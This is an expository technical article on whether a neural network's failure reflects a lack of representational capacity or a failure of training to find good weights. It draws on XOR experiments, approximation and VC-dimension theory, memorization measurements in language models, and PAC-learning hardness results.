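# Separating capacity from learnability in overparameterized neural networks

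## When a small network fails and a larger one succeeds

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets from examples. A trained network may perform its task badly because it lacks the representational capacity, meaning that no setting of its weights performs the task. A network's capacity is the set of functions that a network of its architecture and size can compute. Alternatively, a good setting may exist that training did not reach. This is a failure of learnability, which is whether a stated training procedure, with stated data and computing power, reliably reaches weights that perform the task.

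When a small network fails at a task and a larger one succeeds, the small network may have lacked capacity, or training may have failed to find a solution it could represent. Researchers and engineers often conclude from this comparison that the small network lacked capacity. They are sometimes correct, but the conclusion can be wrong even in very small examples, because the larger network may differ in more than the functions it can represent.

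### Networks and training

The basic component of a network is the neuron, or unit. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum z through a fixed activation function σ. A neuron with inputs x, weights w and bias b therefore outputs σ(w·x + b). Two common choices for σ are the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, max(0, z), which outputs zero for any negative sum, and the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A network's parameters are its weights and biases, though people often call both "weights".

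Neurons are arranged in layers, each feeding the next, and the hidden layers are those between the input and the output. *On the Quality of the Initial Basin in Overspecified Neural Networks* (Safran and Shamir, 2015) defines depth as the number of layers and width as the number of neurons in the largest layer. A function class is the set of all functions a network can compute when its architecture (the wiring and the activation function) is fixed and its weights can take any value. *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks* (Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir, 2014) separates the question of what this class contains from how much computation it takes to find a good member of it.

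Training needs a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones on the training examples. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each one, the computer works out how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it fastest. The learning rate scales the step. Training usually starts from a random initialization, a set of small random weights, because hidden neurons that began identical in every respect would receive identical updates and stay identical. Since gradient descent uses only local information, two runs from different random starts can end in different places, one good and one bad. The training procedure includes the optimizer (gradient descent or a relative of it), the initialization, the data and their order, the number of steps, and hyperparameters such as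 the learning rate.

Training error is the error on the examples used in training, and test error is the error on new examples. A network with low training error and high test error has fitted its training examples without learning the general rule. A network whose training error stays high has not fitted even those examples, and this is the failure people most readily blame on capacity. The textbook section *Improving Generalization* treats poor performance on the training set as a sign of underfitting, which it describes as "the model is too simple to represent the data". It recommends trying more width or depth, but also checking other algorithms and parameter settings.

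The word "overparameterized" has two meanings in this literature. Usually it means that a network has more parameters than it needs to fit its training data. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) calls a problem with D parameters, N training examples and q outputs per example overparameterized if D > qN, because the data then impose fewer equations than there are unknowns. Elsewhere the word means that a network has more parameters than it needs to represent the target function, which is the function that produces the correct answers. Brutzkus and Globerson (2018), in *Why do Larger Models Generalize Better?*, begin with the first meaning and switch to the second in their theorems.

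### The larger-network inference

Written out, the usual reasoning runs as follows.

1. Under a certain training procedure, a small network fails at the task.
2. Under the same procedure, a larger network performs the task.
3. Enlarging the network changes only what it can represent.
4. Therefore the small network could not represent any function that performs the task. It lacked capacity.

Steps 1 and 2 are observations. Step 3 is a premise that people seldom state, but the conclusion does not follow without it. If enlarging a network also raises the chance that gradient descent reaches good weights, a small network could fail and a larger one succeed even though good weights existed for the small one.

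Adding neurons to a layer never removes a function from those the network can represent, because setting every weight of the new neurons to zero makes the larger network compute exactly what the smaller one did. *The Loss Surface of XOR Artificial Neural Networks* (Mehta, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) uses the same construction to show that the solutions of small networks sit inside the loss landscapes of larger ones. This doesn't establish that adding neurons changes only what the network can represent.

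Training both networks with "the same procedure" can also make the comparison unfair. According to Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, a guide to tuning, a fair comparison of networks with different numbers of hidden layers requires tuning the learning rate separately for each, since the best rate generally depends on the architecture. Reusing the larger network's learning rate may therefore handicap the small network. Tuning the rate for each is fairer, but the two networks are then no longer trained in the same way.

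### XOR, worked through

XOR, or "exclusive or", is small enough for anyone to check the inference by hand. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree. All four input pairs serve as training examples, so training error and test error are the same.

A linear model, which has no hidden layer, answers 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive and 0 otherwise. To compute XOR it would have to satisfy four conditions, one for each input:

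- (0, 0): b ≤ 0
- (1, 0): w₁ + b > 0
- (0, 1): w₂ + b > 0
- (1, 1): w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0

Adding the conditions for (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Adding the other two gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. No weights satisfy both, so no training procedure can succeed. A single hidden neuron with a ReLU or sigmoid activation does not help, because its output never falls as its weighted sum grows, so the boundary between the 1s and the 0s can still only be one straight line.

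Two hidden ReLU neurons are enough to compute the XOR of two binary inputs. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018) gives suitable weights. For some n ≥ 1, the hidden neurons compute h₁ = max(0, n(x₁ − x₂)) and h₂ = max(0, n(x₂ − x₁)), and the output neuron applies a sigmoid to h₁ + h₂ − n/2. If the inputs agree, both hidden neurons output 0 and the sum is −n/2. If they differ, one hidden neuron outputs n and the sum is n/2. The sigmoid maps these sums to values below and above one half, which approach 0 and 1 as n grows.

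Frankle and Carbin then trained networks of this form from random initializations, with 1,000 runs for each width and 10,000 steps per run. The parameter counts in the table follow from the architecture.

| Hidden neurons | Parameters | Runs that classified XOR correctly | Runs that reached zero loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 49.1% | 17.6% |
| 4 | 17 | 78.3% | 55.3% |
| 6 | 25 | 92.5% | 76.8% |
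| 8 | 33 | 96.8% | 87.5% |
| 10 | 41 | 98.5% | 92.9% |

Every network in the table can represent XOR, so a lack of capacity explains none of the failures. If someone trains the two-neuron network once and the ten-neuron network once, at these rates there is about an even chance (0.509 × 0.985) that the small one fails and the large one succeeds. It would then be wrong to infer that the small network lacked capacity. The same inference would be correct if a network with one hidden neuron failed and one with two succeeded.

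Whether a small network trains successfully can depend heavily on its starting weights. Frankle and Carbin took ten-neuron networks that had reached zero loss, pruned them to two neurons, reset those two to their original random weights and trained them again. These pruned networks reached zero loss about 80% of the time, compared with 17.6% for two-neuron networks with fresh random weights. Both groups had the same capacity, so the results show how much success can vary with the starting weights alone. However, finding the good starting weights required training a larger network first, so the method does not make it possible to train only a small network from scratch.

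Brutzkus and Globerson prove that a bad initialization can make a small network fail on a variant of the XOR problem. Their inputs are −1 or 1, the neurons are ReLUs without biases, and the output weights are fixed, half at +1 and half at −1. The smallest network of this kind that can compute XOR has four hidden neurons, two with each output sign. The inputs (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both require a positive output, so each needs a positive-sign neuron that responds to it. Because the two inputs are opposites, a randomly initialized neuron responds to exactly one of them, and with probability 1/2 both positive-sign neurons respond to the same one. The other input then produces no gradient for either neuron, since a ReLU has zero slope when its sum is negative. The same can happen to the negative-sign neurons with the other two inputs, so at least one pair starts this way with probability 1 − 1/4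 = 3/4. Gradient descent then ends at a network that gets at least one input wrong. With more than 16 neurons of each sign, gradient descent succeeds with probability above 99%, provided the initial weights and steps are small enough.

Success rates on XOR depend on the training set-up. In *Local minima in training of neural networks*, Świrszcz, Czarnecki and Pascanu (2016) trained two-neuron networks on XOR by gradient descent, and 23% of runs succeeded with ReLU neurons compared with 90% with sigmoid neurons. In *Optimal Convergence Rate in Feed Forward Neural Networks using HJB Equation* (2015), XOR training always succeeded, whatever the architecture, but on a harder modulo-2 task the success rate rose from about 25% with four hidden neurons to nearly 100% with fifteen. Researchers also disagree about why runs fail. Some studies of XOR found local minima (weight settings that no small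 change improves) with high loss. Others found none, though Mehta and colleagues point out that these studies often used different loss functions. Because the cause is disputed, "stall" is a safer term for a run that stops improving before it reaches a solution.

The two meanings of "overparameterized" also differ in this example. XOR has four examples with one output each, so any network with more than four parameters is overparameterized by the counting rule. The network with one hidden neuron has five parameters but cannot fit the data. The ReLU network with two hidden neurons has nine parameters, but it needs both neurons to represent XOR.

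### Two objections

One objection to the larger-network inference is that extra parameters make optimization easier. Livni and colleagues report that networks larger than necessary are easier to train, and they explain why in the extreme case. When the last hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are training examples, one can generally keep the random hidden weights fixed and train only the output weights, a problem in which every local minimum is a global minimum. They add that networks of that size will overfit. Safran and Shamir show that, under mild conditions, a wider network is more likely to start at a point from which some path leads to the lowest loss without the loss ever increasing, though they do not claim that gradient descent will follow that path. Extra parameters may speed up training only slightly. *Dissecting a Small Artificial Neural Network* (2025) reports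 that an XOR network with 18 hidden neurons converged faster than one with two only in the late phase of training. If this objection is right, the inference's hidden premise is false, but the distinction between capacity and learnability still holds, because the objection relies on it.

The other objection questions the distinction itself. Nobody uses an architecture without some procedure for setting its weights, so training is part of the system. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that the optimizer affects the "effective expressivity" of a class of models, meaning the solutions that training can reach, and that judging expressivity from the architecture or data alone could mislead people who are choosing a model. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, likewise describes the central object of deep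 learning theory as "a coupled system" that includes the training dynamics as well as the function class. A result from Świrszcz and colleagues gives this view some support. They built a "flattened" variant of XOR with four points, two in each class, that lie close to a single line but that no straight line can divide correctly. Networks with two sigmoid neurons solved it in 62% of runs with gradient descent and in none with Adam, a popular optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight. With seven neurons, Adam solved it in 58% of runs. For someone who will only use Adam, a two-neuron network that can represent the solution is hardly better than one that cannot. A defender of the distinction can reply that the successes under gradient descent prove that good weights exist, so lack of capacity cannot explain Adam's failures.

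### A larger network or different training

Whether to use a larger network or change the training depends on why the small network failed. A larger network usually needs more computation, both during training and each time someone uses it. That extra computation may be unavoidable if the small network lacked capacity, and further work on its training is then wasted. But if the small network could have done the task, adding size is at best a computationally heavy fix, and it may not work.

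Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained transformers to multiply pairs of four-digit numbers. A two-layer transformer got only about 1% of products right, even on its training examples, and a twelve-layer one did no better. They then kept the two layers and added a second loss, which penalized errors in predicting the running sum that determines each digit and its carry. Accuracy rose to 99%. They also cite an earlier experiment in which a fine-tuned model with two billion parameters levelled off at 95%. Two layers were therefore enough, although the results from the two larger models alone would have been good reason to try a still larger network. Designing the second loss required knowing how long multiplication works. For tasks that are less well understood, a larger network may still be the more practical choice, even when the smaller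 one has enough capacity.

The same dispute arises over learning agents, programs that choose actions and adjust their weights according to the rewards they receive. In a social dilemma, each agent gains by defecting, or risks exploitation by cooperating, although all do better if all cooperate. Suppose that agents with small networks end up defecting and agents with larger networks cooperate. The small networks may have been unable to represent a cooperative strategy, or training may have failed to produce one they could represent. This is harder to settle than for XOR because each agent's training data depend on the actions of other agents that are also learning, so enlarging the networks can change the data too.

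## Capacity: what a network of a given size can represent

A network has the capacity for a task if, for some setting θ of its weights, the function it computes, f_θ, is good enough at the task. To say that a network lacks the capacity is a stronger claim, because it covers every possible θ.

One set of weights that computes a function proves that the network has the capacity to represent it, whether the weights come from gradient descent, from pruning a larger network or from a person setting them by hand, as researchers have done for addition. No number of failed training runs can prove that a network lacks the capacity, because each run visits only a few of the possible settings. The proof that a linear model cannot compute XOR instead covers all possible weights.

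Capacity is a property of the whole function class, so a trained network may compute a much simpler function than its architecture allows. *Model Complexity of Deep Learning* (Hu, Chu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with the class of functions ax² + bx + c. Setting a = 0, b = 1 and c = 1 gives the straight line x + 1, although the class also contains parabolas.

### What a capacity claim depends on

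A claim that a network can do a task is incomplete unless it states the tolerated error. In *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks*, Mukherjee and Talukdar (2026) show how to approximate any function on the interval from 0 to 1 whose slope never exceeds C, using a staircase built from neurons that output 0 below a threshold and 1 above it. C/ε such neurons, rounded up, are enough to keep the error within ε everywhere. For f(x) = x, ten neurons can achieve an error of 0.1 but not 0.01, because a staircase with so few steps must miss the line by more than 0.01 somewhere.

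Capacity depends on architecture as well as size. A ReLU network with d inputs and one output needs hidden layers at least d + 1 neurons wide to approximate every continuous function. With narrower layers, it cannot approximate some continuous functions, no matter how deep it is.

Numerical precision and input length matter most for transformers, the architecture behind current language models, in which each position in a sequence gathers information from other positions through attention. A transformer can apply the same weights to inputs of any length n, so theorists ask what a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute at every length. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the answers, which compare transformers with logic circuits of fixed depth and moderate size. A transformer that calculates with a constant number of bits can recognize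 only patterns in the class AC⁰, which such circuits can recognize with AND, OR and NOT gates. If the number of bits grows in proportion to log n, the limit rises to TC⁰, which also allows majority gates. AC⁰ provably excludes the majority function, so no fixed-depth transformer with constant precision can tell, at every input length, whether most of the input bits are 1. This limit doesn't apply at a single fixed length, where the task is a finite table that a large enough network can store.

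What a network can represent also depends on how people run it. In chain of thought, a transformer writes out intermediate symbols and reads them back before answering. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that with a polynomial number of these symbols and logarithmic precision, one idealized type of transformer recognizes exactly the patterns that an ordinary computer can recognize in polynomial time. Without the intermediate symbols, the TC⁰ limit applies. As of August 2026, it was still unknown whether TC⁰ is smaller than polynomial time, so some claims about what transformers cannot do without chain of thought rest on a conjecture.

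Even the number of parameters depends on a convention. *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2021) counts only nonzero weights. *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) counts a weight once even if it is used in many places. For language models, the main choice is whether to include the embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for each symbol in the vocabulary.

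### Why universal approximation does not settle the matter

People sometimes cite universal approximation theorems as proof that a neural network can represent anything. Mukherjee and Talukdar state a version from 1993 for networks with one hidden layer and a continuous, non-polynomial activation function. For every continuous function f on a bounded box of inputs and every error ε > 0, there is a width m at which some such network stays within ε of f.

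The width m depends on f and ε, and no single width works for every function. With one input, for example, a hidden layer of m ReLU neurons produces a graph made of straight pieces with at most m bends, so it cannot follow a function that rises and falls many more times than that. If a network with 50 hidden neurons has failed at a task, the theorem guarantees that some width would be enough, but we can't tell from it whether 50 is.

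More precise theorems specify network sizes. A 1993 result by Andrew Barron bounds the average squared error of the best network with m + 1 hidden neurons by a constant divided by m, where the constant depends on how quickly the target function oscillates. Such a result can show that a given size is enough, but it doesn't rule out a smaller network that would also work. Establishing a capacity limit requires a lower bound, which is a proof that every network below a certain size fails.

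### VC dimension and memorization capacity

Many lower bounds rely on the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which applies to networks that label inputs 0 or 1. A function class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling them, some function in the class produces those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017, *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*). A straight line can separate three points in the plane in every possible way if they do not all lie on one line, but no set of four points allows this. The VC dimension of a linear model with two inputs is therefore 3. Such a model cannot, for example, produce the XOR labelling on the corners of a square.

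For ReLU networks with W parameters and L layers, Bartlett and colleagues proved that the largest possible VC dimension lies between constant multiples of W·L·log(W/L) and W·L·log W. Deeper networks can therefore shatter more points with the same number of parameters. If the training set is larger than the VC dimension, the network cannot represent every possible labelling of it, but it may still be able to represent the task's actual labels, because real labels usually follow some pattern.

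Telgarsky proved a stronger limit for random labels. Suppose a ReLU network has p parameters, l layers and m neurons, and n points are labeled at random. If n is at least 8pl²·ln(8emp(l + 1)) + 4·ln(1/δ), then with probability at least 1 − δ, every setting of the weights mislabels at least a quarter of the points. For 1,000 parameters, two layers, 50 neurons and δ = 0.01, the formula requires about 480,000 points. This is a limit on capacity because it holds for every setting of the weights, though the true limit may be much lower.

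Memorization capacity, a related measure, is the largest N for which a network can fit N examples whatever their labels. The VC dimension requires this only for some set of N inputs, while results on memorization usually cover every set of inputs that are not too close together. Vardi and colleagues proved that this stronger requirement adds little to the number of parameters a ReLU network needs. Ignoring logarithmic factors, about √N parameters are enough to memorize any N such examples, and no network with substantially fewer could shatter even one set of N points. *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (2024) extends this kind of result to transformers.

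By this measure a million examples would need only about a thousand parameters. The construction packs many labels into the digits of each weight, so for N examples each weight needs about √N bits, or roughly a thousand here, compared with the 16 or 32 used in ordinary training. Vardi and colleagues also left open whether gradient descent could find such a solution, so their theorem establishes capacity but not learnability.

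### Depth separation

Two networks with similar numbers of neurons can differ greatly in capacity if one is deeper. Telgarsky proved that for every whole number k ≥ 1, there is a function that a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 neurons computes exactly. Any ReLU network with at most k layers and at most 2^k neurons differs from that function by at least 1/64 on average over inputs between 0 and 1, whatever its weights. The deep network has fewer neurons than the 2^k limit only when k is fairly large. At k = 10, the deep network has 3,012 neurons and the limit for the shallower networks is 1,024. At k = 20, the deep network has 24,012 and the limit is 1,048,576.

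The proof uses a tent-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Three ReLU neurons in two layers compute it:

τ(x) = max(0, 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − 1/2)).

Feeding the output of one tent function into another doubles the number of peaks, because the inner function rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0, taking the outer function through its peak twice. Ten tents in sequence use 30 neurons and make 512 peaks, with 1,023 bends between 0 and 1. A network with one hidden layer would need at least 1,023 neurons to compute the same function, because each neuron can add only one bend.

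*The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* (2015) describes a function that a small three-layer network can express but that no two-layer network can approximate beyond a certain accuracy unless its width grows exponentially with the number of inputs. So when a deeper network succeeds where a shallow one failed, a lack of capacity is a plausible explanation. But the paper constructs its function to separate the two architectures, and showing that a shallow network lacks the capacity for a practical task requires a lower bound for that task.

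### Counting bits

Another way to prove a capacity limit is to count how much information the weights can hold. Suppose a task consists of N yes-or-no questions whose answers come from fair coin flips, so that the network has no rule to learn and must store every answer. If the network has P parameters of b bits each, there are 2^(Pb) possible settings of the weights. Each setting gives one list of answers, and there are 2^N possible lists, so the network cannot produce them all if Pb is less than N.

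With N = 1,000,000, P = 50,000 and b = 16, the weights hold 800,000 bits. The network can therefore represent at most one in 2^200,000 of the possible lists of answers, so it almost certainly cannot give all the right answers, however it is trained. Doubling the number of parameters removes this obstacle, and it would be correct to conclude from the comparison that the small network lacked capacity. The argument also improves on Telgarsky's limit for the network with 1,000 parameters. With 16 bits per parameter, that network cannot fit every labelling of more than 16,000 points.

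If a fraction e of the answers may be wrong, each parameter setting covers more lists of answers, and the requirement falls to Pb ≥ N(1 − H(e)), where H(e) = −e·log₂ e − (1 − e)·log₂(1 − e). In the example, the smallest e that meets this requirement is about 0.03, so the count rules out perfect recall but not 96% accuracy.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) show in *Physics of Language Models* that, in general, storing N facts, each with T equally likely values, requires at least N·log₂ T bits in the weights. They explain that the facts must be random because a designer who knew a fixed set in advance could build them into the architecture and need no parameters. For tasks that follow a rule, the size of the answer table is a poor guide to the capacity needed. A table of products of two four-digit numbers has 81 million entries, but a short program generates all of them.

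Having enough bits does not guarantee that a network can do the task. Different parameter settings often compute the same function, for example when two hidden neurons swap places, and the architecture may exclude the function the task requires. At 16 bits per parameter, the XOR network with one hidden neuron holds 80 bits, far more than the four bits needed to specify the task's answers, but it still cannot compute XOR.

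### Measured bits per parameter

A weight stored in 16 bits can hold at most 16 bits of information. Researchers measure how much language models store in practice by training them on random data and testing how much of it the models can reproduce.

Allen-Zhu and Li generated biographies of fictional people with random birth dates, birthplaces, universities, subjects and employers. Apart from the name, each biography contained about 47.6 bits of information. They trained GPT-2-based networks with 1 million to 500 million parameters on biographies of 10,000 to 10 million people. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best networks stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. When each fact appeared only 100 times, the best networks stored about 1 bit per parameter. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits barely reduced storage, but rounding them to 4 bits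 reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

The number of exposures affects storage enough to mislead someone comparing network sizes. The data on a million such people, including their names, amount to about 55 million bits. By Allen-Zhu and Li's figures, a network with 35 million parameters should store almost all of this data after 1,000 exposures but would probably store much less after 100. If a network twice as large succeeded after 100 exposures, the smaller one would appear to lack capacity, even though more training would have been enough.

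Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained GPT-2-style networks with 100,000 to 20 million parameters for a million steps on sequences of 64 symbols, each chosen at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. They then calculated how many bits each network saved in encoding its training data. As the dataset grew, the total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. On the largest dataset, 8 million sequences, one network stored only about 55% as many bits as it did on smaller datasets, and Morris and colleagues expected more training to raise that figure. They describe their measurements as a lower bound on capacity because gradient descent may not find the best weights.

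In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest one-layer transformer that could perfectly memorize a set of random facts after seeing each fact up to 40,000 times. Counting every parameter, they found that these models stored 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for the larger datasets.

| Study | Random data | Exposures to each item | Bits per parameter |
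|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies | 100 | about 1 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies | 1,000 | about 2 |
| Morris and colleagues | Symbol sequences | about 256 or more | 3.51 (16-bit), 3.83 (32-bit) |
| Basareh and colleagues | Three-part facts | up to 40,000 | 2.04–2.19 |

Differences in study design may explain part of the spread. For example, Morris and colleagues give credit for partly learned sequences, while Basareh and colleagues count only datasets that the network learned perfectly.

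How one counts parameters can matter more than any of this. In the largest experiment by Basareh and colleagues, the network stored 49,920 facts, or about 700,000 bits. It had about 316,000 parameters in its embedding table and 4,617 outside it. The network therefore stored roughly 2.2 bits per parameter counting the table, or about 150 without it. A 16-bit number can't hold 150 bits, so most of the information must have been in the table.

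Basareh and colleagues also showed that the network size needed depends on tuning. When they tuned only the learning rate and batch size (the number of examples per training step), the number of parameters needed outside the table grew faster than the number of facts. When they also tuned settings such as the learning-rate schedule, the width needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. The architecture and data were the same in both cases, so much of the network's apparent limit was due to insufficient tuning.

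All these figures are lower bounds on how much networks can store. The gap between 2 or 4 bits and the ceiling of 16 could come from limits on what the architecture can represent or on what training can find, and the measurements do not distinguish between these explanations.

### Room to fit the training set

If an overparameterized network can fit its training inputs under any labels, then some setting of its weights fits the correct labels with zero training error. If the training error still stays high, the cause is not a lack of capacity to fit the training set.

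Having more parameters than examples does not guarantee that a network can represent their labels, as the XOR network with one hidden neuron shows. A theorem can sometimes provide that guarantee. Eric Baum proved in 1988 that one hidden layer of N/d threshold neurons can give any two-class labelling to N points with d inputs each, provided the points are in general position (roughly, have no special alignment). For 50,000 such examples with 1,000 inputs each, 50 neurons are enough. Capacity can also be tested by training the network on random labels. Fitting them proves that the network can represent those labels, but a failure to fit them could again be due to training rather than capacity.

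A network with enough capacity to fit its training set may fit it without learning the general rule. When Morris and colleagues trained a network on real text, error on new text began to fall only once the dataset was too large for the network to memorize.

The network may also be unable to represent the general rule. Suppose someone trains a network with one hidden layer of 50 ReLU neurons on 50 points from the function made of ten tents. The network has 151 parameters and can fit all 50 points exactly, but its output can bend at most 50 times, and the target bends 1,023 times. Its errors on new inputs would then reflect a lack of capacity, even though it is overparameterized and fits its training data perfectly.

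## Learnability: what a training procedure can find

Capacity depends only on the network, while learnability also depends on the target function, the training procedure, the data and the available computation. A complete claim about learnability has this form: after procedure A has trained the network on m examples for T steps, the network's error on the target is at most ε in at least a fraction 1 − δ of runs. Changing any of these terms can change whether the network counts as having learned the target. In Frankle and Carbin's experiment, for example, the six-neuron networks learned XOR if the standard is success in nine runs out of ten, but the two-neuron networks meet the standard only if it is lowered to two runs in five.

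Repeated training runs can measure learnability under one procedure, but showing that every procedure would fail requires a proof. Most such proofs assume that some other computational problem is hard.

### Enough examples and enough computation

Training may fail because there are too few examples to single out the right function, or because finding a function that fits them takes too long. Livni and colleagues treat the number of examples needed and the training time required as separate questions, and the two can differ enormously.

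Suppose a network's weights have N possible settings, at least one of which is always correct. A setting with error above ε agrees with a random example with probability less than 1 − ε, and with m independent examples with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The chance that any such setting fits all m examples is therefore below N·e^(−εm). This is at most δ if

m ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

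A network with 1,000 parameters of 16 bits each has N = 2^16,000 settings. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives about 111,000 examples. With that many, any setting that fits them all is very likely to be at least 90% accurate on new inputs. But trying the settings one by one could take 2^16,000 attempts, so finding one that fits is infeasible without a better search method.

When the number of functions is infinite, the VC dimension V replaces ln N. Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues proved that, for some distributions of inputs, any learning algorithm needs at least a constant times (V + ln(1/δ))/ε examples. An algorithm that always fits its training data needs at most a constant times (V·ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε. So in the worst case, a class with more capacity needs more data.

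### The PAC definition

The standard formal definition of learnability is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. Let H be a class of functions that label strings of d bits. An unknown target f* belongs to H, and an unknown distribution D generates the inputs. The learning algorithm receives examples (x, f*(x)), with each x drawn from D, and returns a function f. It PAC-learns H if, for every target f* in H, every distribution D and every ε and δ between 0 and 1,

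Pr[ P_{x∼D}( f(x) ≠ f*(x) ) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ.

The inner probability is the error of f on a new input. The outer probability is over the random choice of training examples and any randomness in the algorithm. The algorithm is probably (with probability 1 − δ) approximately (up to error ε) correct. It is efficient if it runs in time polynomial in d, 1/ε and 1/δ, and f can label a new input in polynomial time.

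The PAC guarantee is much stronger than most users of neural networks need, because it covers every target in the class and every distribution. So a proof that no efficient algorithm PAC-learns a class leaves open whether gradient descent can learn a particular target from natural data. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) surveys variants that fix the distribution, add errors to the labels or let the algorithm choose its own inputs.

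### Proper and improper learning

The PAC definition above does not require f to belong to H. A proper learner always returns a member of H, while an improper learner may return a function from outside H. Training a network of the same size as the one that generated the data is proper learning, while training a larger one is improper.

The oldest clear example of the difference between capacity and learnability uses logical formulas. A literal is a variable or its negation. A 3-term DNF (disjunctive normal form) formula joins three terms with "or", and each term joins any number of literals with "and". A 3-CNF (conjunctive normal form) formula joins any number of clauses with "and", and each clause joins at most three literals with "or".

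Every 3-term DNF formula has an equivalent 3-CNF formula, which one can write down by choosing one literal from each term in every possible way. For example,

(a ∧ b) ∨ (c ∧ d) ∨ e

becomes

(a ∨ c ∨ e) ∧ (a ∨ d ∨ e) ∧ (b ∨ c ∨ e) ∧ (b ∨ d ∨ e).

The 3-term DNF formula (a ∧ b) ∨ (c ∧ d) ∨ e can be rewritten in 3-CNF by forming a clause from each way of choosing one literal per term. If any term is true, all its literals are true, so every clause contains a true literal. If all three terms are false, each contains a false literal, and the clause made from those three literals is false. The reverse translation is not always possible. The 3-CNF formula (a ∨ b) ∧ (c ∨ d) needs four terms in DNF: a ∧ c, a ∧ d, b ∧ c and b ∧ d, so the 3-CNF class is strictly larger than the 3-term DNF class.

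Learning the larger class is easy. The algorithm starts with every possible clause of at most three literals and deletes each clause that some positive example makes false. Every positive example satisfies all of the target's clauses, so the algorithm deletes none of them. The resulting formula therefore rejects every negative example, and it accepts every positive one because every clause that a positive example makes false has been deleted.

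In 1988, Pitt and Valiant proved in *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples* that no efficient algorithm can learn such DNF formulas properly unless RP = NP. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a proposed proof of a "yes" answer can be checked in polynomial time. RP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a randomized algorithm can solve in polynomial time, answering "yes" at least half the time when the answer is yes and never when it is no. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ.

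The proof for three terms turns graph coloring into a learning problem. Coloring a graph's vertices with three colors so that no edge joins two vertices of the same color is NP-hard (a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP). Each vertex i gets a variable and a positive example in which only variable i is 0. Each edge between i and j gets a negative example in which only variables i and j are 0.

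- If a coloring exists, make one term per color by joining the variables of all vertices that do not have that color. The red term accepts the positive examples of the red vertices. It rejects every negative example, because at least one end of each edge is not red. The same holds for the other two colors.
- If a 3-term DNF formula fits the examples, color each vertex according to a term that accepts its positive example. If neighbors i and j shared a term, that term could contain neither variable i nor variable j and no negated variables, so it would wrongly accept the negative example for their edge.

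One could therefore solve the coloring problem with a proper learner by drawing its training data uniformly from these examples and setting ε below the error that a single mistake would cause.

Learning the larger CNF class takes more data but far less computation. With 20 variables, there are 3^60, or about 4 × 10^28, ways to write a three-term DNF formula, and 9,920 possible clauses of up to three literals. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the earlier formula gives about 700 examples for the DNF class and 69,000 for the CNF class. The deletion algorithm needs fewer than a billion clause checks, whereas trying every DNF formula could take 4 × 10^28 attempts.

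This example disproves the hidden premise of the larger-network inference as a general rule, because a learner restricted to the small class can fail where one that uses a larger class succeeds, even though the small class contains the answer. As *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* points out, a problem that is hard when the learner must output one form of hypothesis may still be easy when it can output another. The example does not show that widening a neural network has the same benefit, because it changes the learning algorithm as well as the class.

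### Networks that are hard to fit

Similar results hold for neural networks. In *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks*, Goel, Klivans and colleagues (2020) studied networks that add or subtract the outputs of k ReLU neurons without biases. When a single neuron can fit the data exactly, linear programming finds its weights w in polynomial time by solving w·x = y for each input x with a positive label y and w·x ≤ 0 for each input with a zero label. If no exact fit exists, finding the weights with the lowest squared error is NP-hard. With two or more neurons, training is NP-hard even when an exact fit exists.

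The proof for two or more neurons again uses coloring, this time of hypergraphs, whose edges can join more than two vertices. Each vertex corresponds to an input coordinate and each neuron to a color. One training example per vertex requires the neurons' outputs to sum to 1, so at least one neuron must give that vertex a positive weight. One example per edge requires the outputs to sum to 0, which is impossible if one neuron gives all the edge's vertices positive weights. Further examples prevent the network from subtracting any neuron's output. The network can fit all the examples if and only if a valid coloring exists.

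Unless P = NP, every polynomial-time training procedure for two-neuron networks must fail on some datasets that such a network can fit perfectly. Goel and colleagues call these datasets "pathological" because they are built only to encode a hard problem. They say their results are consistent with the success of overparameterized training, since polynomial-time algorithms can fit the data when the network has enough neurons. They suggest that improper learning with larger networks may be necessary to make such problems tractable.

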